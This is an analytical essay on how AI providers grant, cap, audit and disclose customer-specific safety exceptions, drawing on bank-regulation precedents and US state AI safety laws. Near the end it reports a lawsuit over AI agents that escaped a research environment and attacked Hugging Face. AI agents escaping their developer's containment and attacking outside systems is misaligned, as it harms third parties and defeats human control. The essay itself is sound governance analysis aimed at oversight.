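The hypothetical AI provider could get from 85 points to 60 in much the same way, by reclassifying its three high-severity exceptions as medium and two of its medium ones as low. These five spreadsheet changes would bring it within its cap without changing any customer's access. As at the bank, omission would be the easiest method. For example, an account manager might fail to mention that a customer resells its access.

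One countermeasure is to keep every version of a request and investigate changes that move it across a threshold. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but one risk system kept them all. Most officers didn't know about it, and the risk department rarely used it. The study therefore shows that such a log can expose manipulation, but not whether it deters it. The bank also checked a random sample of loan documents afterwards, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent manipulation.

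Independent approval has stronger support. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied 75,000 home mortgage applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval for loans above a certain level of risk. Berg compared loans on either side of that threshold, which moved during the study, and found that involving risk managers cut default rates by more than half.

That effect is large, but it may not carry over fully to AI exceptions. In Brown and colleagues' study, Swiss credit officers only partly reversed the inflated ratings that loan officers proposed. A provider can make review more effective by basing severity classes on facts a reviewer can verify, such as which filter is off and how many people have access, and letting the reviewer assign the class.

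### Raising the limit or changing the measure

Managers can also remove a breach by raising the limit or changing how they measure the risk. JPMorgan Chase did both in January 2012, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed its spare deposits, had made huge bets on whether companies would pay their debts, and it lost at least $6.2 billion on them that year.

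The bank limited the office's value at risk, an estimate of how much its investments might lose in a day under ordinary market conditions. The office's limit was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million.

- **January 16:** The office's trading broke both limits.
- **January 23:** The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, raised the bankwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. Each answered the request with the words "I approve."
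- **January 30:** The bank approved a new model for the office. Applied to the holdings of January 27, it gave a value at risk of $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model.
- **End of March:** The face value of the bets had reached $157 billion, up from $51 billion at the end of 2011. The office had not broken its limit again under the new model.
- **May:** The bank went back to the old model after finding errors in the new one.

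The bank told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it hadn't changed the model to give traders more room to take risk. It said the old model overstated the risk and the new one was meant to meet upcoming international standards. Some staff probably believed this. But the email asking for the higher limit predicted that the new model would cut the office's risk figure by 44%, and Dimon later testified that the model "allowed them to take more risk".

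Even if the new model had been right, the bank needed to lower the limit when it switched models. The office had been 39% over its limit under the old model. To keep it equally far over under the new one, the bank would have had to cut the limit from $95 million to $47.5 million. Staff had recommended $70 million, which would still have brought the office within its limit, but the bank didn't make even that cut. Ina Drew, who ran the office, explained that "everything can't happen at once".

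The subcommittee concluded that the bets could not have tripled without the new model. That may overstate the model's importance. The office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in four months. In April it exceeded one of them by more than 1,000%, and nobody made the traders reduce their positions. The bank might well have ignored further breaches of its value-at-risk limit too.

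An AI provider with 85 points and a cap of 60 could make the same move by switching to weights of 1, 2 and 4, which would bring its total down to 58, under the cap. It might even have a good argument that the old weights were too strict. If it also lowered the cap in proportion, to 41 points, anyone who wanted a higher cap would have to argue for it openly.

The provider should also report both totals for several months, as JPMorgan normally did when it introduced a new risk model. The FDIC made a similar comparison before it changed the measure of capital. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. These lessons are reasonable, but they come from one well-documented failure, and nobody has tested how often they would prevent similar failures.

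Requiring a senior signature to raise a limit is weak protection. Dimon told investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk team. A better rule would stop all new exceptions while the provider is over its original cap, even if the board has agreed to a temporary increase. The increase would give staff time to close exceptions in an orderly way, but would not allow them to grant more. It would have to end automatically, and anyone asking for another would have to list the exceptions the provider had closed in the meantime.

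This rule could make a hospital wait for an urgent security test because the provider had granted too many exceptions to others. The provider could let a reviewer approve an urgent request if another exception with at least as many points closes on the same day.

### Giving exceptions another name

The provider could also meet its cap by no longer calling some arrangements exceptions. If it moved ten low-severity and six medium-severity customers into a new standing programme, its total would fall from 85 points to 57, but those customers would keep the same access. Writing an exception into the general policy also lowers the total, and may extend the weaker safeguard to everyone.

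Creating a programme can be the right decision, and a provider shouldn't avoid it because it would complicate the figures. It becomes a problem when relabelling exceptions as a programme also makes room for more exceptions under the cap.

Bank regulators have faced similar tricks. A bank could split a large loan on one house into two smaller ones. Suppose it lends $300,000 on a $400,000 house, 75% of its value, and later adds a $70,000 home-equity loan. Neither loan reaches 90% alone, but together they total 92.5%. The 1999 guidance from the Federal Reserve and other regulators requires the bank to combine them, and the full $370,000 counts towards the cap unless the bank has further security.

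The guidelines also exclude loans that a bank intends to sell promptly. Bankers asked what "promptly" meant, and the regulators settled on 90 days. A loan the bank still holds after that generally counts. An AI provider could treat trials the same way. A two-week test of a relaxed filter would start to count on the fifteenth day, even if the sales team still called it a test.

A loan can also leave the total once the borrower has repaid enough, or provided enough extra collateral, to bring the ratio back within the limit. Similarly, an AI exception would leave the total only when the safeguard is working again, not when the customer is moved to a programme or the policy is rewritten.

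Renewed exceptions should count in full toward the cap, even though the bank rules exclude loans that a bank renews without lending new money. That exclusion makes some sense for banks because they have already taken the risk, but an AI provider that renews an exception chooses to accept another period of risk that it could have avoided.

The most reliable countermeasure to relabelling is probably to count every account whose safeguards are looser than a fixed baseline, such as the published policy as of January 1. Exceptions, programmes and special contract terms would all count towards the same total, although each could have its own limit within it. Relabelling an exception would then not lower the total for any safeguard that is a software setting, but the total would not include unwritten promises of lenient enforcement.

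The baseline will need updating if a provider replaces a clumsy filter with a better one that blocks less. The provider can then publish the total under both the old and new baselines for a year. The bank rules show that regulators found precise definitions necessary, but there is little evidence on how much relabelling those definitions prevented.

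## How a company can audit its own exceptions

A provider can keep its exceptions within a cap and still approve careless customers, go easier on large ones or rely on compensating controls that don't work. An internal audit can look for these faults by comparing outcomes, checking for favouritism, deciding old requests again and testing the controls. These checks need a complete list of exceptions, so the provider should first compare its register with the live settings.

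### Comparing outcomes

ProSight's *Risk Appetite and Exceptions/Exception Tracking and Management*, a guide for bank risk managers, suggests checking whether loans with exceptions performed as well as other loans in the same category. According to the OCC, a bank that repeats this analysis over time can learn which types of exception are associated with a higher chance of default.

An AI provider would learn much less, because serious misuse is much rarer than default. If 40 exceptions go a year without an incident, the provider can conclude with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk per exception is below about 7%. The penetration testing firm in the running example has an assumed risk of 1 in 5,000 with its compensating controls, so the clean record can't rule out a risk more than 300 times the assumed one.

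A provider with few exceptions can't reliably tell whether they add risk by comparing customers with and without them. Even if exceptions doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the provider would need about 2,300 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 40 exceptions, collecting that much data would take 58 years.

The provider can learn faster from more frequent events. These include requests that break the customer's agreed terms, compensating controls that fail, and near misses, such as when the device check stops a thief who has a tester's password. Suppose 20% of ordinary security firms have at least one such event a year, and exceptions raise this to 40%. If the provider compared 40 exempt firms with 400 similar ordinary ones, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

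The provider should interpret these signals carefully, because penetration testers set off many alarms in their normal work. It should count only flagged requests that a reviewer confirms were outside the approved purpose, and the reviewer shouldn't know which customers are exempt. It should also compare security firms with other security firms. Even then, a low rate of small violations doesn't prove that a rare disaster is unlikely, because a customer may follow every rule until someone steals its login details.

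If the exception switched off monitoring, exempt customers can have fewer recorded cases than ordinary customers even when more of them misuse the model. Suppose 10 in 1,000 ordinary customers seriously misuse the model each year, and monitoring catches nine of them. Among exempt customers, 20 in 1,000 do so, but the remaining checks catch only six.

The audit should record the outcome for these customers as unknown, not as zero. Auditors can still use evidence that doesn't depend on stored prompts, such as complaints from victims, unusual logins, sudden changes in usage and the customer's incident reports. If the customer keeps the data, the contract could let an auditor inspect a random sample on the customer's premises. A provider that can't get any of this evidence has a good reason to set an earlier end date for the exception.

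### Testing for favouritism

The simplest test is to compare how often the provider approves requests from large and small customers. The table shows invented results for 60 requests to relax a cyber filter.

| Evidence in the request | Large customers approved | Small customers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Incomplete | 3 of 4 | 5 of 24 |
| All requests | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

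The totals exaggerate the problem, because large customers sent complete evidence more often, and size made no difference when the evidence was complete. The suspicious cases are those with incomplete evidence. If size didn't matter in those cases either, chance alone would favour large customers this strongly about 6% of the time. This doesn't prove favouritism, but it is a reason for the auditor to read those files.

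US bank examiners have a detailed method for reading such files. The law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex, and discretionary exceptions are an obvious place to look for violations. For example, some mortgage lenders cut their rates for borrowers who had a competing offer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found statistically significant disparities in who got these exceptions, according to *The CFPB's Summer 2023 Supervisory Highlights*, a summary by the law firm Manatt.

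The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for examiners, concentrates on marginal applicants, who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because discrimination is more likely among them. With customer size in place of race or sex, an AI provider could follow much the same steps:

1. Collect refused requests from small customers and approved requests from large ones, all for the same kind of exception and from the same year.
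2. Set aside the refusals that were hopeless and the approvals that had no real flaws.
3. For each reason for refusal, find the refused customer who came closest to meeting the standard. Examiners call this the benchmark applicant.
4. Look for approved customers who were no better qualified than the benchmark. Examiners call these overlap approvals.
5. Ask whoever made the decisions to explain each overlap in writing, and check the explanation against other files.

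Suppose the provider refused a small security firm because it could show written authorisation for only nine of its last ten jobs, but approved a large firm that could show it for only seven. The second decision is an overlap approval. The reviewer might explain that the large firm had much stronger login controls. The auditor would then check whether strong login controls also helped small firms with missing authorisations get approved.

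Examiners also compare how much help each applicant got. In one of the OCC's examples, a bank approved an applicant whose debts were 42% of income after it counted overtime pay. It refused another at 46% without counting overtime, which would have lowered the figure to 41%, so the examiner uses 41% in the comparison. At an AI provider, an account manager might ask a large customer for a missing document, while a small customer with the same gap is refused. Both decisions could follow the written rules, so the auditor should note who got a chance to correct their request.

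A company auditing its exceptions for favouritism should count a customer's importance as a finding, not as an explanation. The handbook's advice on excuses is also useful, except on this point. Examiners may accept a bank's explanation that it made an "accommodation loan" to someone referred by an important customer, because doing a favour for a good customer is not necessarily illegal discrimination. Providers can usually favour large customers legally too, but such favours are what the audit is meant to find.

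A provider might also say that some reviewers are stricter than others. The OCC tells examiners to ask whether the strict and lenient staff served similar mixes of applicants. If the lenient reviewer handles most of the large accounts, the difference in strictness is how those customers get favourable treatment.

Most AI providers probably have too few similar requests for a full comparison. The OCC has a simpler procedure for commercial loans, which also vary a lot. Examiners generally take up to ten recent refusals and at least ten similar approvals. They compare each file with the bank's written standards instead of directly with the other files, and look for departures from those standards that helped or hurt one group. An auditor could do this for AI exceptions in a week or two.

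The same method can test the terms of exceptions, since a provider might approve everyone but give large customers later end dates and fewer compensating controls. It can also compare individual employees. Replying to a banker's question, the newsletter Compliance Action (1999) suggested an audit whenever a lender overrides more than 5% of its credit scores, a threshold it offered only as a rule of thumb. The audit would look for patterns by branch and loan officer.

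Comparing files can miss two problems. Requests that never reach a reviewer leave no file, so the auditor should also count customers whom sales staff discouraged from applying. A rule can also disadvantage small customers even if staff apply it to everyone equally, as with Microsoft's requirement that a customer have an account team or belong to an eligible programme. Lawyers call such unequal effects disparate impact. In a July 2025 bulletin, *Fair Lending*, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, but an AI provider can still ask how many careful small firms a rule excludes and whether a different test of safety would let them in.

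### Deciding again without the customer's name

A file review checks whether past decisions were sound. The auditor picks files at random, checks them for defects and asks a reviewer who was not involved in the original decision to decide the case again.

The auditor has to define a defect in advance. It could be a missing end date, an approver from the sales department, or a compensating control with no record of a test. If a share *p* of files are defective, the chance of finding none in *n* random files is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), which gives examiners a table of sample sizes, turns this into a formula for the number needed at confidence level *C*:

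*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 5% of files are defective, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one defective file. Reaching the same chance takes 29 files if 10% are defective and 299 if 1% are.

The formula assumes a large population, and the OCC uses it for groups of about 100 or more. A provider with 40 exceptions should review all of them. If a provider has 120 exceptions and six are defective, reviewing 47 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one defective exception.

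If an auditor finds no defects in 59 files, the defect rate is probably below 5%, though there may still be defects in the files not checked. If the auditor finds one, the rate could be as high as about 8%. The OCC also forbids examiners to change the confidence level or the acceptable defect rate after they have picked the files, because they could then choose a standard that the sample meets.

Random selection can miss the most dangerous files, so the auditor should also pick some deliberately. Good candidates are exceptions that a senior manager approved over a reviewer's refusal, those renewed several times, and those for the largest customers. The auditor can report the faults in these hand-picked files but can't use them to reliably estimate how common faults are among the rest.

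The second decision should be blind. Before the new reviewer sees a file, someone removes the customer's name and revenue, the account manager's comments and the original decision. The file keeps the facts that bear on risk, such as the model, the relaxed safeguard, past incidents and the evidence for each compensating control.

Suppose the new reviewer would refuse six of the 40 open exceptions, and five of those six belong to the provider's ten largest customers. If refusals were unrelated to customer size, a split at least this lopsided would happen about once in 500 times. Either the provider has been too generous to large customers, or the first reviewer knew something that isn't in the files. The auditor can usually find out which by asking. The auditor should also have a second blind reviewer decide some of the files, because careful reviewers sometimes disagree.

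Hiding a customer's identity is difficult because details in the request can reveal it. For example, a company with 300,000 employees and its own satellites is easy to recognise. The number of users also suggests a customer's size, but it affects the risk, so the file should give it in broad bands. The auditor can ask the reviewer to guess each customer's name, and can't treat the review as blind if most of the guesses are right.

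A company can also test reviewers with invented requests. The OCC mentions matched-pair testing, in which two testers pose as similar applicants. A provider could write two versions of a request, identical except that one customer is worth $200,000 a year and the other $4 million, and assign them to reviewers at random. One pair would prove little, but a consistent gap over several dozen pairs would be strong evidence that revenue affects decisions. Reviewers at a small company might spot the fakes, though.

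A blind review can't catch a false or slanted file. If an account manager left out that the customer resells its access, both reviewers will miss it. The auditor should confirm a few facts at the source, for example by asking the hospital whether it authorised the test.

### Testing the compensating controls

An exception often depends on controls that nobody has tested since the customer signed. In the running example, the controls cut the yearly chance of serious misuse from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. If they have stopped working entirely at one in ten such customers, the average chance per customer is about 1 in 2,600, almost double what the provider thinks it accepted.

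Small failure rates add up. If 40 customers each have four controls, and each control independently works 95% of the time, about seven customers will have at least one broken control at any given time.

The auditor should try to defeat each control instead of reading a description of it. The table gives examples for the penetration testing firm.

| Control | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant logins | Try to log in with only a password | The login works |
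| Company-controlled devices | Connect from an unregistered laptop | The model answers |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Contact an address that isn't on the approved list | The connection goes through |
| Background checks | Ask for the records of ten of the 40 testers | A record is missing or dated after the tester got access |
| Monitoring | Send an agreed, harmless request that should raise an alert | Nobody responds within the promised time |
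| Automatic end date | Let a test account's exception expire | The filter stays off |

The provider needs the firm's permission to test the firm's own systems, and the contract should grant it from the start. Only a few people should know the test date, because staff who expect a test alert will respond faster than usual. After a failure, the auditor should check whether other customers share the fault, because a broken login service at one company might affect fifteen others.

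*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. System audits show whether controls such as access limits and monitoring work in live use. They cost less than model audits because ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work, and the results stay valid for longer. Most compensating controls are part of these systems. An exception that relies on the model refusing certain requests needs more frequent tests, since people keep finding new ways around refusals.

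Gomez and colleagues list audit frequencies from yearly to continuous. They cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly test could miss three releases. A company might sensibly test the controls on high-severity exceptions every quarter and after each major release, and those on other exceptions once a year. Favouritism tests and blind reviews need enough decisions to compare, so running them once a year is probably enough.

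### Who should run the tests

The people who approve exceptions shouldn't be the only ones who check them. Many companies divide this work using the three lines model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies to AI companies. The first line runs the business and manages its risks. The second advises and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors.

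For safety exceptions, the first line is the account managers and product engineers, who gather evidence about customers and fix broken controls. The second line is the safety reviewers, who can track outcomes and run routine control tests. Internal audit should repeat a sample of those tests. It should also run the favouritism tests and blind reviews itself, because these are checks on the safety reviewers' own decisions.

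In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is taking, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Without internal audit, directors who don't work at the company full time depend on executives for nearly everything they know about its risks.

Schuett also suggests that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. This would be particularly useful for exceptions that leave no trace in the software. For example, an employee may know that a sales manager promised to phone a customer before any suspension, which the four tests would probably miss.

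Schuett wrote that, judging by public information, leading AI developers did not seem to have an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking companies' governance and organisational controls, as opposed to particular models and security standards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they are managing the most serious risks adequately, but the companies can choose who does this.

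A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have its head of audit bring in specialists. The last option suits exceptions because few people understand both auditing and AI. It also lets an employee keep control of the exception register, which would be valuable to attackers, and show each specialist only the files they need.

### Cost and independence

Executives may object that an audit takes up busy people's time. For a provider with 40 exceptions, it would take roughly 500 hours a year: 120 for the blind review, 320 to test four controls twice a year for each customer, and 60 for the favouritism test. At $100 an hour, that is $50,000 a year, or $1,250 per exception.

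If the audit finds one customer whose controls have all failed, and nobody would otherwise have noticed for a year, it prevents $270,000 of expected damage. But the provider bears only a tenth of the damage in this example, so it saves $27,000. The audit must find two such customers to be worth its cost to the provider, although one is enough to make it worthwhile for society. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to audit too little.

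Audits can also slow decisions and annoy people. Schuett accepts this but argues that some delays are in the company's own interest because rushed releases can be expensive. That argument is weaker for exceptions, where a delay mostly hurts a customer with legitimate work to do. But most of these tests examine exceptions already in force, so they needn't hold up new requests.

The objection about independence is harder to answer. The head of audit answers to the board in theory, but Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the work. They can delay access to files, cut the audit budget or move a troublesome auditor to another job. The board can make this harder by approving the budget and audit plan itself and by deciding the head of audit's pay and dismissal. Auditors also shouldn't move straight into a sales team whose exceptions they have just reviewed.

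An internal auditor who is independent of management still works for the company, and may judge exceptions only by the company's own losses. The audit should therefore check whether reviewers fully counted harm to outsiders. Outside auditors can help, but internal ones usually have access to more information.

Auditors can also miss problems they are looking for. In a hypothetical example from the OCC, examiners find loans with exceptions that the proper officer never approved. The bank's loan reviewers and internal auditors had both checked for this and reported no such problem, so the examiners investigate why both failed. An AI provider could test for this by planting a few defective files in the sample and counting how many its auditors catch.

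Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. But this link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and nobody has measured the effect of internal audit on safety exceptions at an AI company. The case for control testing is the strongest, because a test that gets past a control directly proves that the control has failed.

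### What the board should see each quarter

Directors need enough detail to notice a problem but not so much that they stop reading. The OCC notes that bank reports typically compare results with the limits the bank has set, and that directors learn more from a trend than from a single figure. The table applies this to the hypothetical provider, whose 40 exceptions add up to 85 severity points.

| Item | Last quarter | This quarter | Limit |
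|---|---|---|---|
| Open exceptions on the register | 36 | 40 | 50 |
| Severity points | 74 | 85 | 60 |
| Exempt customers' share of requests | 27% | 30% | 25% |
| Exceptions past their end date | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unrecorded exceptions found | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Exceptions with a failed control | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Exceptions with too little monitoring to judge outcomes | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Refusals that a senior manager overruled | 1 | 3 | None, but the report names each one |

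The safety team can produce these figures, and the head of internal audit should add a short statement on how reliable they are. In this case, the head of internal audit would warn that seven exceptions had been missing from the register, so the first three rows may be too low. The statement should also include the number of controls the auditors tested, because four failures out of 20 would be much worse than four out of 160.

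Once a year, the report should include the results of the blind review and the favouritism test. A serious finding, such as a high-severity customer whose controls have all failed, shouldn't wait for the next quarterly meeting.

ProSight recommends separating serious exceptions from minor ones and giving managers and directors different amounts of detail. The board could get a paragraph on each high-severity exception, with its reason, end date and approver, and only totals for the rest. Directors would also benefit from reading one complete file each quarter, chosen by the head of audit, because they can't judge the reasons for exceptions from a total of 85 points.

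The report should end with the decisions the board has to make, because the cap no longer limits anything if directors only note the figures. This provider has been over its cap on severity points for two quarters. Directors could order managers to close enough exceptions to get back under the cap by a fixed date, or they could raise the cap and record in the minutes who voted for it and why.

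## What outside auditors, regulators and the public can see

An internal audit goes to the provider's board, which has little reason to publish it. People outside the company, including those whom misuse would harm, need another way to find out how many customers have weaker safeguards. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers since September 2025, but these laws mainly address catastrophes and only partly cover providers' agreements with particular customers.

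### What the state laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

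A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

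The penetration testing firm's exception probably falls outside this definition. Misuse through its account would cause $150 million in damage, well short of $1 billion. Even a $2 billion attack might not count if a thief chose the targets and directed the model throughout. An exception for a biology laboratory is more likely to count, because the law covers help with biological weapons whether or not a person directs the model.

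If an exception involves catastrophic risk, its legality depends on how the provider worded its framework. Suppose one provider promises to screen every request for help with biological weapons, while another promises safeguards in proportion to each customer's risk. If both exempt the same laboratory from screening, only the first has clearly broken its framework. California's law therefore gives providers a reason to write vague frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing the law.

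SB 53 also requires a public report on each new or substantially modified model, including any "generally applicable restrictions" on its use. An exception for one customer isn't generally applicable, so the provider can leave it out. The provider might need to publish a report for a separately trained model that refuses less, but probably not for switching off a filter for one account.

The provider also does not have to tell the state when it departs from its framework. It must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, but an exception does not change the framework itself. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most of these involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already happened.

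Exceptions for the federal government may fall almost entirely outside SB 53. The law excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, repeats much of California's SB 53, including the phrase about generally applicable restrictions. The state amended the act in March 2026 to align it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements, so the state could demand figures on exceptions without passing another law.

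Earlier drafts of the New York act required outside audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check its compliance with the state's act and assess its internal controls, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send the report to the state.

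Under Illinois's law, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor could therefore ask for the exception register and compare it with the live settings, which makes Illinois's law the most likely of the three state laws to reveal exceptions. But if a provider's framework lets a senior manager approve exceptions, the auditor might find 40 approved exceptions and no deviations from the framework.

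| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | Already in force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who reports departures from the framework | Nobody has to | Nobody has to, unless the state adds a rule | The outside auditor |
| Regular outside inspection | None | None | Yearly audit |
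| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These penalties are small compared with a big contract. In the earlier example, refusing the customer worth $4 million a year costs the provider an expected $200,000, while agreeing costs it $30,000 in expected damage. Suppose the exception also breaches the framework, which could bring a $1 million penalty. If the state has a 10% chance of finding out, agreeing costs an expected $130,000 and is still cheaper. Refusing becomes cheaper only when the chance of discovery passes 17%. With a $3 million penalty, a 6% chance would be enough. Audits make discovery more likely, so they can change the decision even if fines stay the same.

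The July 2025 version of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice comes closer to covering exceptions than California's law does. Companies that sign it agree to review at least once a year how well they have followed their safety framework, including any times they didn't follow it and why. The public may see only summaries of the framework and model reports. The law behind the code, the AI Act, lets the European Commission demand documents and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the code covers only what the EU calls systemic risks, so, like the state laws, it leaves out most of an ordinary usage policy, such as a rule against tracking people without their consent.

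### When a secret exception makes a policy misleading

Even if granting an exception breaks no safety law, a provider might break the law by describing its safeguards inaccurately. California and New York forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Neither state punishes a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

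Consumer protection law covers ordinary usage policies too. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception, which still guides its cases, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. No court seems to have ruled on safety exceptions for AI customers, so the last column of the table is a judgement about how that test would apply.

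| Public statement | What the provider keeps private | Probably misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| "We monitor all use of our models for abuse." | Ten customers have no monitoring | Yes |
| "We monitor use for abuse. Approved customers may qualify for less monitoring." | Ten customers have less monitoring | No |
| The same statement | Customers with less monitoring send 90% of requests | Arguable |
| "We take safety seriously." | Any exception | No, because the statement is too vague |

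Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclose that some customers can get exemptions. These disclosures protect the companies legally, but readers can't tell from them how common the exemptions are.

Those most at risk may also find it hardest to bring a consumer case. The hospital in the running example never bought anything from the AI provider and may never have read its policy, so it would struggle to show that the policy misled it. A state attorney general acting for the public has a better chance.

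In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the main rule against misleading investors, but a half-truth can. A provider that sells shares could therefore say nothing about its exceptions, unless another law required disclosure. But it would take a serious legal risk by telling investors that every customer works under the same safeguards, particularly if an exempt customer brought in a fifth of its revenue.

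California is already using general law of this kind against an AI company. It sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and nuisance law. The suit concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI should have contained in its research environment. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack.

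California alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on this, and OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Although the case is about testing rather than customers, if the argument succeeds, a state could use it against a provider that advertised a safeguard and privately switched it off for its largest customers.

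The complaint also suggests that it is hard for outsiders to get information. The attorney general says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even a state investigating a known attack can struggle to learn what happened, and researchers who only suspect that a customer has an exception have no subpoena power.

### How far outside auditors could see

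On November 18, California proposed mandatory oversight. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. California has also enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

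The recommendations focus on dangerous models, emergency shutdowns and AI that designs its own successors. They could still apply to exceptions if verification during deployment covers the settings customers use. A verifier who tests only the standard product might confirm that the cyber filter works well without learning that it is off for customers who send 30% of requests.

An audit of exceptions would need to define deviations more broadly than an audit of compliance with a framework. It could count every account whose safeguards are looser than the provider's public description, regardless of who approved the difference. The auditor would also need permission to test compensating controls, the contracts of the largest customers, and a random sample of refused requests for exceptions to check for favouritism.

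Illinois requires developers to hire their own auditors. This is a weakness because a developer might not rehire an auditor who finds too many problems. Before 2008, investment banks also hired the firms that checked their mortgages. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor from a registry and billing the developer.

Bank examiners have more access, because they work for the regulator and US law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs. They can read the exception report, pull the underlying files and ask why two similar borrowers got different answers. The public sees little of this, since the findings are mostly confidential. But a regulator can see problems and still not act on them, as happened with Washington Mutual.

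New York may be the state best placed to copy this approach, because its Department of Financial Services also supervises banks. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act on November 17, and the department's new office has opened registration for AI developers. But the act doesn't give the department's office an examiner's power to inspect a developer's files. The office could issue a regulation asking developers for a table of their exceptions and still be unable to check it against the live settings.

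Employees can reveal what an auditor misses, such as an exception promised to a customer by phone. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report internally. A safety reviewer may well qualify, but an account manager who overhears the promise probably doesn't and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 offers little help to either of them if the exception concerns only the ordinary usage policy.

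### A public report that names no customers

A provider could publish useful figures without identifying anyone. The table shows what the hypothetical provider's quarterly report might contain, with made-up numbers.

| Item | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Open exceptions | 40 |
| Severity | 28 low, 9 medium, 3 high |
| Main safeguard relaxed | 17 filters or refusals, 20 monitoring or storage, 3 contract terms or enforcement |
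| All accounts with looser safeguards than the published policy, including programmes | 260 |
| Exempt customers' share of requests | 30% |
| Customers with an exception | 22 of the 100 largest, 18 of the other 900 |
| Median age of open exceptions | 11 months |
| Requests decided | 10, of which the provider approved 6 and refused 4 |
| Approvals after a senior manager overruled a refusal | 3 |
| Exceptions that reached their end date | 14, of which 10 were renewed, 2 ended and 2 continued without renewal |
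| Known serious incidents | 0 |
| Exceptions with too little monitoring to judge outcomes | 11 |

A reader would learn less from the count of 40 than from the facts that large customers are 11 times as likely as others to have an exception and that half of this quarter's approvals overrode a reviewer. Neither fact proves the provider did anything wrong. Large customers may have stronger controls or more unusual needs, but the provider would have to explain the difference publicly.

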